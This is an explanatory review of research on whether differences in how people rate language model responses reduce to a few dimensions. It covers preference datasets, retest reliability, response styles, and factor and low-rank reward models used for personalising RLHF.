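# Do individual differences in preferences over language model responses reduce to a few dimensions?

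## What does it mean for differences between raters to have few dimensions?

People who use language models such as ChatGPT or Claude do not all want the same answer to the same question. Companies train these models partly by showing people several responses to a prompt, recording which ones they like better, and adjusting the model to write more like those. Raters are the people who score or compare the responses. They often disagree, and some of their disagreement comes from lasting differences in preference rather than inattention or passing changes of mind. Researchers call these lasting differences preference heterogeneity.

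*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response includes "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", and another includes "Remember that healing takes time". A religious reader may well prefer the first, while a secular reader may find it presumptuous, even though both have understood it correctly.

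Such splits may be correlated or unrelated. Perhaps readers who want to hear about faith also want longer and warmer replies to questions about tax, in which case one or two scores per person would predict most of that person's choices. This matters in practice because a model that gives its users a handful of settings can serve their differences only to the extent that those settings capture them.

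### From judgments to a reward function

Researchers mainly collect preference data through pairwise comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two responses, or ratings, in which a rater scores each response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that comparing responses is often much easier for people than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Ratings carry more information, since a researcher can turn scores into a ranking but cannot recover scores from a ranking. However, ratings are harder to compare between people, because one rater's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

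Research on this question repeatedly uses two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, PRISM. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them then held conversations, typically six each, with a pool of 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. They told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the scores.

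Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose among four responses, most of them written by a model instructed to make them express different values. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and for 2,582 of the prompts at least ten people judged the same set of responses.

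The usual next step is to fit a single reward function to everybody's choices. A reward function gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, higher for responses that people like more. Nobody observes this number directly. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links it to choices by turning the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that a rater picks one of them:

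$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. An advantage of one unit raises the probability to 0.73, and an advantage of two units raises it to 0.88. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding ten to the reward of every response doesn't change them. Researchers fit the model by finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The reward is often a weighted sum of the response's features, in which case fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

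This formula has no term for the rater, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism. A common fix multiplies the reward difference by a number β for each rater, which is large for raters whose choices closely follow the shared reward and small for those who choose erratically. This accounts for differences in carelessness but not in taste. If β cannot be negative, a careful rater who likes what others dislike gets a fitted β near zero, as does a rater who clicks at random.

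The personal version of the model gives rater $u$ a reward of their own:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + w_{u,2}\,\phi_2(x,y) + \dots$$

Here each $\phi_k$ measures one feature of the response, and the personal weight $w_{u,k}$ is how strongly this rater rewards that feature, or penalises it if the weight is negative.

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, judge responses by length and hedging (phrases such as "this may depend on your situation"). Ana's weight on length is +1 and Ben's is −1, and both give hedging a weight of −2. If two responses differ only in that one is a unit longer, Ana picks the longer one with probability 0.73 and Ben with probability 0.27. If they differ only by one unit of hedging, each rater picks the less hedged one with probability 0.88. If one response is both a unit longer and a unit more hedged, the reward difference is 1 − 2 = −1 for Ana and −1 − 2 = −3 for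 Ben, so Ana picks that response with probability 0.27 and Ben with probability 0.05. They will usually agree on this last pair, although their tastes in length are opposite. How often raters agree therefore depends a good deal on which responses they see.

If Ana and Ben contribute equally to the data used to fit one reward function, half of their pooled choices on the length-only pair favour the longer response. The fitted weight on length is therefore zero, and the model gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen, even though each person's choice is predictable 73% of the time. The pooled choices look just like those of one person who does not care about length. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recounts a similar case from work by Dumoulin and colleagues, in which a model trained on one rater who likes both short and long texts, but not medium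 ones, behaves very differently from a model trained on two raters who each like one extreme. Such cases are much easier to tell apart when a dataset records who made each choice and includes several choices from each person, as PRISM and Community Alignment do.

A weighted sum also implies that if some length is good, more is better. To represent a rater who wants three paragraphs rather than one or ten, we need an ideal-point model, in which each rater prefers the response closest to their own ideal point.

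### Three senses of "dimension"

Responses vary in many ways. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) measures thirteen features of each response, including length, bold type, emoji and links. Reward models represent a response internally with thousands of numbers. These counts describe the responses, so they would be the same even if there were only one rater.

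The dimensions that matter on average are a separate matter, and so are the dimensions on which people differ. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, make the separation explicit by writing each rater's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The shared part gives the population direction, the set of weights that describes what raters reward on average. For Ana and Ben it is 0 on length and −2 on hedging, so on average they penalize hedging and are neutral on length. Ana's deviation is +1 on length and Ben's is −1. Both deviations are 0 on hedging, so the two raters differ only on length.

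In this example, hedging matters greatly to people but does not divide them. The language of a reply is a real case of the same thing. Almost anyone who asks a question in Italian wants a reply in Italian, so a reply in Finnish would lose nearly every comparison, but a rater's weight on "answers in my language" would barely distinguish that rater from others. *From Weights to Words* (2026) excludes such features in its instructions for generating preference dimensions. The instructions require trade-offs where some people actively prefer each end, and they reject "quality axes" on which one end is simply better.

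Most features lie somewhere in between. Fradkin and colleagues estimated both the average effect of a feature and how much it varies between users, using votes on Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival gains 0.39 units of reward on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between users, so about 9% of users prefer the shorter one. Emoji add only 0.10 on average, but the standard deviation between users is 0.99, and 46% dislike them. An analyst who looked only at averages would conclude that emoji hardly matter. These standard deviations may include changes in one user's taste from vote to vote as well as lasting differences between users, because Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as independent.

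The same contrast appears when people state their priorities. PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities to them from 0 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that helpfulness averaged 89.6 with a standard deviation of 14.3, while reflecting the participant's values averaged 54.2 with a standard deviation of 26.3. Some of the difference in spread arises because the scale leaves little room to differ above 90.

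Differences between raters have few dimensions when a small number of latent axes reproduces nearly all of the deviations $\delta_u$. A latent axis is an unobserved dimension that the researcher infers from raters' choices. Suppose a researcher measures thirteen features and finds that raters differ on all of them. If the raters who like length more than average also like headers, tables and bold type more than average, always in the same proportions, then one number, the rater's position on a latent axis, reproduces four of that rater's deviations. Raters can therefore differ on many features and still differ in few dimensions. If the thirteen weights instead vary independently and by similar amounts, describing each rater takes thirteen numbers. The researcher has to choose and defend what counts as "few" and "nearly all".

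Raters can differ along one axis in direction or only in emphasis. Ana and Ben differ in direction, because they want opposite things. Two raters with length weights of +0.5 and +2 differ only in emphasis, because both tend to prefer the longer response, choosing it with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.88. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, calls the difference in emphasis reweighting and distinguishes it from reversal, the difference in direction. The distinction matters to a designer because when people only reweight, they all favour the same end of the axis as the average rater. A model tuned to the average then at least leans the right way for every user, whereas with reversal it leans the wrong way for some of them.

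### Four possible answers

Researchers who expect a few axes usually build that assumption into their methods rather than argue for it. In *LoRe* (2025), Avinandan Bose and colleagues proposed low-rank reward modelling, in which all raters share a small set of reward functions and each rater has a short list of personal weights on them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples of what a shared function might score. This approach is attractive because, once the shared functions are in place, learning a new user's weights should take only a handful of comparisons. But the researcher picks the number of functions, so a method of this kind returns a few axes whatever the raters are like. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) is unusual in explicitly calling low dimensionality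 an assumption.

Another view is that raters fall into a few types. Researchers would then sort raters into groups, by demographics or by the pattern of their choices, and fit one reward function to each group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses a different method, points out that very fine groups leave too little data in each, while coarse groups hide differences within them. Simulations can also make types look more distinct than they may be. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), the researchers programmed sixty artificial raters to form three groups of twenty that favour concise, detailed or technical responses. Types can be described with axes too. If each type has its own weights on the same features, the differences between three types need at most two axes. The types view adds the claim that raters cluster,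 with few people between the clusters.

The third possibility is that raters have many separate tastes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, traces preferences to the task, the user's expertise, culture and values, and passing circumstances such as urgency or stress. It concludes that no static model can capture the situational part. Higashi describes a stricter version, in which a person may like or dislike particular items for reasons that no position on shared axes can predict. If most taste were like that, adding axes would not improve predictions much.

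Finally, stable differences between raters may be small, or too small to measure with the available data. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not reliably improve prediction on either PRISM or Community Alignment, though they allow that weaker preferences, or preferences their method encodes badly, could still exist. Chen and colleagues found that people in PRISM do differ stably, above all in how they weigh length, but that half a dozen conversations per person are too few to estimate the weights precisely.

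In psychology, five broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) summarise a good part of how people answer personality questionnaires, even though ordinary language has words for countless differences between people. These traits seem to replicate well across the globe, though less well outside rich and educated societies, according to *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia*. This makes it tempting to think that a few dimensions could also summarise differences in how people judge chatbot responses, which would be convenient.

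The analogy with personality proves nothing by itself, because a personality questionnaire asks people to describe themselves in general terms, whereas preference data record choices between particular texts. A few dimensions may summarize one better than the other. Psychologists also disagree about how far personality itself can be reduced. *Nuanced HEXACO*, a meta-analysis built around a six-trait scheme, accepts broad traits as useful summaries but raises the possibility of hundreds of narrower ones beneath them. *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms* quotes a researcher who considers any choice of three, five or six broad domains "an arbitrary decision".

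Studies of taste are a closer comparison, and their results depend on what people judge. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated abstract artworks and faces. Private taste made up 75% of their taste in the artworks and 40% in the faces. Higashi used ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters and found that differences in emphasis were enough to describe how people judge faces. For artworks, 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population on an axis from abstract to figurative, but that share was much smaller when a different group judged the same works.

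## How much disagreement between raters is stable?

Before asking how many dimensions disagreement has, a researcher needs to know how much of it would remain if the same people judged the same responses again. If a hundred raters chose by tossing coins, any two of them would disagree on about half of all pairs of responses, but a rater's choice on one pair would not help predict that rater's next choice. Researchers use factor models to find tastes that go together in the same person, and cluster analyses to find people who keep choosing alike. Coin tosses contain neither, but both methods would still return some pattern because every finite dataset has chance coincidences.

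### What a 50/50 vote can mean

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare responses A and B once, and 500 pick each. Every rater might waver, finding A better at one moment and B at the next. The raters might instead form two equal camps that firmly disagree. Or nobody might have a preference, and raters choose only because the form requires an answer. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not help decide between these explanations, but asking the same raters again would help, and so would adding a "no preference" button.

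| What the raters are like | Share choosing A | Same choice when asked again | "No preference", if the form allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal, firm camps | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that unless a vote is unanimous, anonymous forced choices cannot determine how much of the disagreement is stable or how many raters have no real preference. A 70/30 vote for response A, for example, could come from a firm majority and a firm minority, or from raters who each pick A with probability 0.7.

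Repeats isolate the lasting part. For each rater, take the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B, and let τ be the variance of this number across raters. Then

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different raters disagree on the pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives two different answers to it. Take a population made up half of people like Ana, who picks the longer response with probability 0.73, and half of people like Ben, who picks it with probability 0.27. Two raters drawn at random disagree 50% of the time, and a single rater changes their answer 39% of the time. The gap of 11 points is half of τ, which is 0.21. The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's lasting taste. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, τ will come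 out too high, so a good retest leaves some time between the two judgments.

Saravanan and colleagues show that a researcher needs both to repeat comparisons and to offer raters a "no preference" button. Without the button, the researcher can't tell raters who waver from raters who are indifferent, and without repeats, wavering looks the same as disagreement between groups with firm, opposing preferences. They have tested their method only on simulated data.

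Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose a different remedy, which is to have raters pick the best of three responses (they call these choices "ternary preferences"). Suppose raters care only about length, half with a weight of +2 and half with a weight of −2, and the three responses are one unit apart in length. Every pairwise vote splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. In the three-way choice, 44% of raters pick the longest response, 44% the shortest and 12% the middle one, whereas each would get a third if nobody cared about length. Using a theorem from econometrics, they show that such choices can recover the full distribution of weights in a population even if each person chooses only once, provided that rewards are weighted sums of features and the responses vary enough.

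In their simulation of two groups with opposite personalities, three-way choices raised accuracy modestly, from 52% and 55% to 58% for both groups. Models trained with knowledge of the true groups reached 76% and 77%. Three-way choices can also show that tastes vary but not whether they last, because raters whose taste in length flipped from day to day would produce the same split of 44, 12 and 44.

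Factor models are estimated from correlations between preferences. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved that if the values people place on responses follow a joint normal distribution, pooled pairwise choices always fit infinitely many patterns of correlation. Having people choose the best of three responses instead leaves only one pattern that fits.

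These limits apply to pooled votes. Chidambaram and colleagues note that ordinary pairs are enough when a dataset links many varied choices to each rater. Each rater must judge at least as many pairs as the reward has features, so thirteen features require at least thirteen suitably different pairs. Thirteen would be enough only if the researcher knew the exact probability of each choice, and a single click gives only a very rough estimate of that probability.

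Pooling can also distort the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous choices when preferences differ. Suppose response A is worth 2 units more than B to 60% of raters and 4 units less to the other 40%. A is worth 0.4 units less on average, yet it wins 54% of the votes, because a vote records which response a rater chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

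*Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) studies the same problem in economics, asking when an analyst can distinguish choice errors from several distinct preferences. It obtains positive results by assuming that there are only a few preferences. That assumption is reasonable in many settings, but here it would assume part of the answer.

### What happens when people judge again

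The largest retest discussed here is about kidney transplants rather than language model responses. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

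Those figures show more inconsistency than they seem to, because pure guessing would give less than 50% on this measure. Someone who tosses a coin six times will usually get more of one side than the other, so on average only 34% of the tosses land on the less common side. On the hardest comparisons, participants were more than half as inconsistent as they would have been by guessing. Keswani and colleagues had also dropped everyone who failed an attention check, so those who remained were a diligent group. Moral judgments about patients may be more or less stable than tastes in prose.

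*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of preferences over language model responses, with only ten people. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal facts about them, and the other without. Three days later they judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases (51 of 75). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first rated one response much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had rated it slightly better.

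With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be from about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 74% for slight ones. Participants could answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so random clicking would have scored below 50%. But the researchers had picked pairs with large differences between the responses, and people might well be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on raters' judgments, but one person can score the same response very differently on different occasions. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one person rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of those 136, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, response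 and model, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases were non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding any opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, when one rater twice scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, the score fell from 87 to 54, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and classed one as a real but unsettled opinion.

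The 44 cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The 20% figure is closer to a base rate, but it covers near-duplicates as well as exact repeats, and the published numbers are hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average gap of 23.7 points over all 683 pairs. That would require the 136 inconsistent pairs to differ by nearly 60 points or more on average, but the 44 exact repeats among them average 35. Some of the gaps may also have arisen without any change in taste. PRISM participants saw up to four responses together, so they may have rated a greeting 100 beside poor responses and 50 beside good ones.

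A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a cleaner measure of how consistent raters are, though on a different task. In it, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and some prompts made the same request in different words. A person's scores for these equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

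*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to notice when experimenters swapped their preference for the opposite one. This suggests they were only weakly attached to individual choices, though someone can forget a choice and still make it again if asked.

### Stable habits that are not tastes

Disagreement that persists when raters repeat their judgments can come from lasting habits that have nothing to do with what they like in a response. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who differ in whether they read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each rater might answer consistently for years, but their disagreement would still be partly about what the word means. Other habits, which psychologists call response styles, concern how raters use the scale.

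Suppose two raters put four responses in the same order, but one scores them 85, 80, 75 and 70 and the other 60, 40, 20 and 0. A factor analysis of raw scores from many such raters would find a strong first axis running from harsh to generous. Subtracting each rater's average removes the difference in generosity, and then dividing by the spread of each rater's scores makes the two sets of scores identical. But the division also erases any real difference in how strongly the raters prefer some responses to others.

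*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation in annotations into parts due to the item, the annotator, and the particular pairing of the two. In its case study, stable tendencies of particular annotators accounted for much of the disagreement. Such a tendency may reflect the annotator's values or merely how strictly they score. For preferences over responses, differences in taste should appear in the pairings, as when one annotator scores long responses unusually high and another unusually low.

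How raters use the scale can also affect how consistent they appear. In PluriHarms, more inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores (correlation −0.65), and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than symmetric noise. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the ceiling of the scale may explain some of the correlation.

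Another habit is how readily a rater calls a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two of them both picked a side, they agreed well. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaJudge* that people who often answered "Neutral" when judging harmlessness also did so when judging helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.73. Only ten people did both tasks, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. If the habit is as stable as it looks, an analysis that codes ties as a middle score could easily produce a dimension that reflects it.

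A subtler error is to mistake differences in carelessness for differences in taste. Suppose all raters share the same taste, with a weight of +1 on length and −2 on hedging, but some choose more consistently than others. A consistent rater might have fitted weights of +2 and −4, and a careless one +0.5 and −1. These weights lie exactly on a line, so a factor model would find a single axis that explains all the variation, on which consistent raters appear to like length and dislike hedging more than others do. But this axis only follows the direction of the taste they all share, so a control built on it would be useless, because every rater prefers the same response.

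*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models this sort of variation directly by letting the sharpness of choices vary while everyone shares the same reward. Researchers can also use repeated items to screen out careless raters. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how people judge the novelty of mathematical proofs, showed raters twelve pairs three times each. Someone choosing at random would match their own majority choice in 27 of the 36 presentations on average. The raters the study kept did so in 33 to 35. The study excluded one rater who had spent about seven seconds on material meant to take at least 90.

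### Stable averages from unstable judgments

People can have stable tastes even when agreement on single judgments is low. In the population of Anas and Bens, everyone has a firm and lasting view about length, yet a rater who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer only 61% of the time. That is about the same as the rate for slight preferences in the ten-person retest.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from lasting differences between people. For a single choice in this population it equals τ, or 0.21. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ such choices when one choice has reliability $\rho$:

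$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Six choices between a longer and a shorter response give a reliability of 0.62, twenty give 0.84 and forty give just over 0.91. Reliability rises because the errors partly cancel while the rater's taste stays the same. Some people in Keswani and colleagues' data fit this pattern of noisy answers and stable taste. Of the 404 participants, 55 changed their answers more than most, although the models fitted to each of their sessions agreed with one another better than most participants' did.

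The formula assumes that every choice reflects the same preference and that the errors are independent. Real pairs of responses differ in many ways at once, so only a few of twenty comparisons may reveal much about a rater's preference for length. A mood that lasts a whole session will not average out within that session, and a rater whose preferences change with the task may need a separate average for each task. These problems may partly explain why Chen and colleagues could not estimate personal weights precisely from PRISM.

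*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and found that the preferences estimated from each half agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.98. This shows that the population average is stable, but the reliabilities would be just as high if there were no lasting differences between raters.

Low reliability also affects how many dimensions a researcher finds. Suppose the taste for length and the taste for headings have a true correlation of 0.6. If six choices measure each taste with a reliability of 0.62, the expected correlation between the two scores is 0.37. With one choice per taste, it is 0.13, and two tastes that largely share a dimension will look almost separate. Dividing by the reliability corrects the expected value but also magnifies the sampling error, so the correction is trustworthy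 only with many raters or many judgments from each.

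## How do factor models find axes that raters share?

A factor model describes a rater's judgment of a response as a weighted sum of the response's positions on a few axes. All raters share the axes, but each rater has their own weights. The researcher estimates both the positions and the weights from who liked what, so the axes don't have to be named in advance.

### One axis in a table of sixteen ratings

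Suppose Ana, Ben and two more people, Carla and Dev, rate the same four responses from 0 to 100.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 75 | 60 | 35 |
| Ben | 50 | 65 | 70 | 55 |
| Carla | 80 | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Dev | 40 | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 65 | 45 |

The researcher first subtracts each response's average rating from its column. This removes what the raters share, such as a general liking for B and dislike of D, and leaves only their differences.

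| | A | B | C | D | Personal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Ben | −10 | −5 | +5 | +10 | −5 |
| Carla | +20 | +10 | −10 | −20 | +10 |
| Dev | −20 | −10 | +10 | +20 | −10 |
| Position on the axis | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | |

Every row is now a multiple of one pattern. Multiplying a rater's weight by a response's position gives the number in the corresponding cell, so four weights and four positions reproduce all sixteen deviations, and one axis is enough. With more axes, each cell is a sum of such products:

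$$\text{deviation}_{u,i} \approx w_{u,1}a_{i,1} + w_{u,2}a_{i,2} + \dots + w_{u,K}a_{i,K}$$

Here $w_{u,k}$ is rater $u$'s weight on axis $k$, and $a_{i,k}$ is the position of response $i$ on that axis. Researchers usually find these numbers with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the one pattern that leaves the smallest squared error, then the best pattern for what remains, and so on. Factor analysis in the strict sense differs slightly because it also separates out the variation in each item that no other item shares.

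To interpret the axis, the researcher reads the responses at its two ends. If A is the longest and D the shortest, "length" is a reasonable name. But the calculation used only the ratings, and A and D may differ in other ways too.

Real tables don't fit this neatly. Suppose A and D also contain emoji, which Ana and Ben like slightly more than Carla and Dev do. Ana's and Ben's ratings rise by 3 points for A and D and fall by 3 for B and C, while Carla's and Dev's do the reverse. The averages stay the same, but one axis no longer reproduces the table exactly. The squared deviations now add up to 2,644. Length accounts for 2,500 of that, or 95%, and emoji for the other 5%. Whether one axis is still enough depends on whether 95% counts as "nearly all".

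If the researcher applied SVD to the original ratings without subtracting the averages, the first axis would account for 96% of the sum of the squared ratings, and all four raters would have almost the same weight on it. That axis would describe how much people like each response on average, which is the population direction, but a reader might mistake it for one very strong dimension along which raters differ.

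### When no two raters see the same prompt

This calculation works only when raters have judged the same responses. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so nearly every response has a rating from only one person. The average rating of such a response is that person's rating, so subtracting it leaves zeros, in which a factor model can't find any axes.

Gaps in the table are less of a problem if enough raters judge the same responses. For *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) needed more overlap than PRISM provides, so they had GPT-4o play its 1,500 participants, using the profiles those people had supplied, and compare responses to 2,262 controversial prompts. Fifty simulated participants judged each pair, which filled about 3% of the table. That was enough for the method, but the resulting axes describe how GPT-4o imitates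 these people. Community Alignment would be a better source for ordinary factor analysis, since at least ten real people judged many of its responses.

Another solution is to stop treating each response as a separate column. A language model can turn any response into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar texts. *LoRe* uses lists of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model. Instead of estimating a position for every response, the researcher estimates a formula that computes positions from embeddings:

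$$\phi_k(x,y) = a_{k,1}e_1(x,y) + a_{k,2}e_2(x,y) + \dots + a_{k,4096}e_{4096}(x,y)$$

The $e$'s are the numbers in the embedding, and the coefficients $a$ are the same for all raters and responses. If Carla picks the longer of two answers about tax and Dev picks the shorter of two answers about cooking, both choices now help estimate the same coefficients, although neither saw the other's responses. The formula also gives a position to responses that nobody has rated.

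However, an axis can only reflect features that the embedding encodes. Reward models usually learn from pooled choices, in which opposite tastes cancel out, so they may barely encode a divisive feature such as emoji. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* tested this on synthetic raters. With features from pooled training, adapting the model to each new rater only raised accuracy from 62.6% to 62.9%. With features learned from data labeled by rater, accuracy was 70.5%. But each new rater supplied only ten choices, and the pooled version had to estimate 1,024 weights from them, compared with 32 for the other version. The pooled features may therefore have contained relevant information that could not be extracted using so few choices.

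### Four low-rank reward models

Low-rank reward models use these shared functions as the features in the personal version of the Bradley–Terry model, so each rater has one weight per function. Usually, the researcher first estimates the K functions together with the training raters' weights, then freezes the functions and estimates only K weights for each new rater.

Three groups developed this design at about the same time, under the names LoRe, PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) and the reward-feature model (Google DeepMind). Variational reward factorisation followed in 2026. The table covers their main tests.

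| Method | K | Comparisons from each new rater | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Chosen from 2 to 50 | 9 | 2,000 simulated raters, each a blend of ten reward models |
| LoRe | Chosen from 2 to 50 | 50 | 40 people comparing summaries of Reddit posts |
| LoRe | Chosen from 2 to 50 | About 4 | 1,286 people in PRISM |
| PReF | 8 | 10–20 | 84 characters played by GPT-4o |
| PReF | 6 | 10–20 | PRISM participants played by GPT-4o |
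| PReF | 8 | 15 | 28 volunteers |
| Reward-feature model | 32 or more | About 30 | Synthetic raters built from 13 features |
| Variational reward factorisation | 8 | 9 | 2,000 simulated raters, each a blend of ten reward models |
| Variational reward factorisation | 8 | 50 | 40 people comparing summaries of Reddit posts |
| Variational reward factorisation | 12 | About 10 | 1,246 people in PRISM |

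**LoRe** requires each rater's weights to be zero or more and to sum to one, so a rater's reward is a blend of the K functions, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. With only one function, every rater would have the same reward. To represent both Ana, who likes long responses, and Ben, who likes short ones, the model needs one function that rewards length and another that rewards brevity. A model that allows negative weights can represent both raters with one function.

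Because LoRe's weights sum to one, K functions let raters differ along at most K − 1 axes. Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this limit on simulated raters with opposing tastes. With one function, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, about chance, while their own model, which uses signed weights, predicted 89%. With two functions, LoRe also reached 89%. The same K can therefore allow different numbers of axes in different models.

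The simulated raters in *LoRe* were blends of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that summed to one, so they satisfied LoRe's central assumption by construction. *LoRe* also paired the responses that each simulated rater scored highest and lowest, which made every choice unusually clear. Nine comparisons from a new rater may be enough under these conditions but too few for a person who wavers between two similar answers.

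**PReF** starts with the table method, applying SVD to a table of choices. It then trains a neural network to compute the resulting positions from the text, and adjusts the functions and weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When fitting started from random numbers instead, the results varied widely between runs. The functions and weights are multiplied together, so an error in one can offset an error in the other, and fitting can reach many different solutions.

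PReF also chooses which questions to put to a new rater. After each answer, it calculates which combination of weights is most uncertain and generates two responses that differ strongly in that combination. If the first answers show how much a rater likes length but not how much they like formality, the next pair contrasts a formal response with an informal one. Fifteen questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than forty random ones. A separate reward model for each simulated user, with no shared functions, needed over 500 comparisons per user to reach its full accuracy.

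Shenfeld and colleagues tested volunteers using functions learned from the 84 GPT-4o characters, each with two traits, such as "concise" or "formal". The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. After 15 questions, each volunteer compared GPT-4o's default answers with versions revised to suit them, and the revised versions won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some volunteers almost always preferred the revised versions, while others were nearly indifferent. The volunteers did not see versions revised for somebody else, so some of the advantage may have come from changes that most of them liked.

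The researchers tested the **reward-feature model** on a harder kind of synthetic rater. They measured 13 features of each response, including length, average word length, share of adverbs and alliteration. Each rater liked or disliked each feature independently of the others, so the raters had many separate tastes. The experiment shows that a factor model can still work for such a population if it has enough functions. After training on 60 raters, the model correctly predicted 55% of a new rater's choices from one comparison, 71% from ten, 77% from thirty and 79% from ninety. A single model for everyone correctly predicted about 63%.

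Thirty comparisons is probably too few for people, because real raters often change their answers, while the synthetic raters always chose the response with the higher total, even when the difference was tiny. In another test, the researchers used eight or ten existing reward models as the raters and gave the system 50 comparisons from each new one. The system matched or beat a non-personalized model in most cases, but the test included only examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority.

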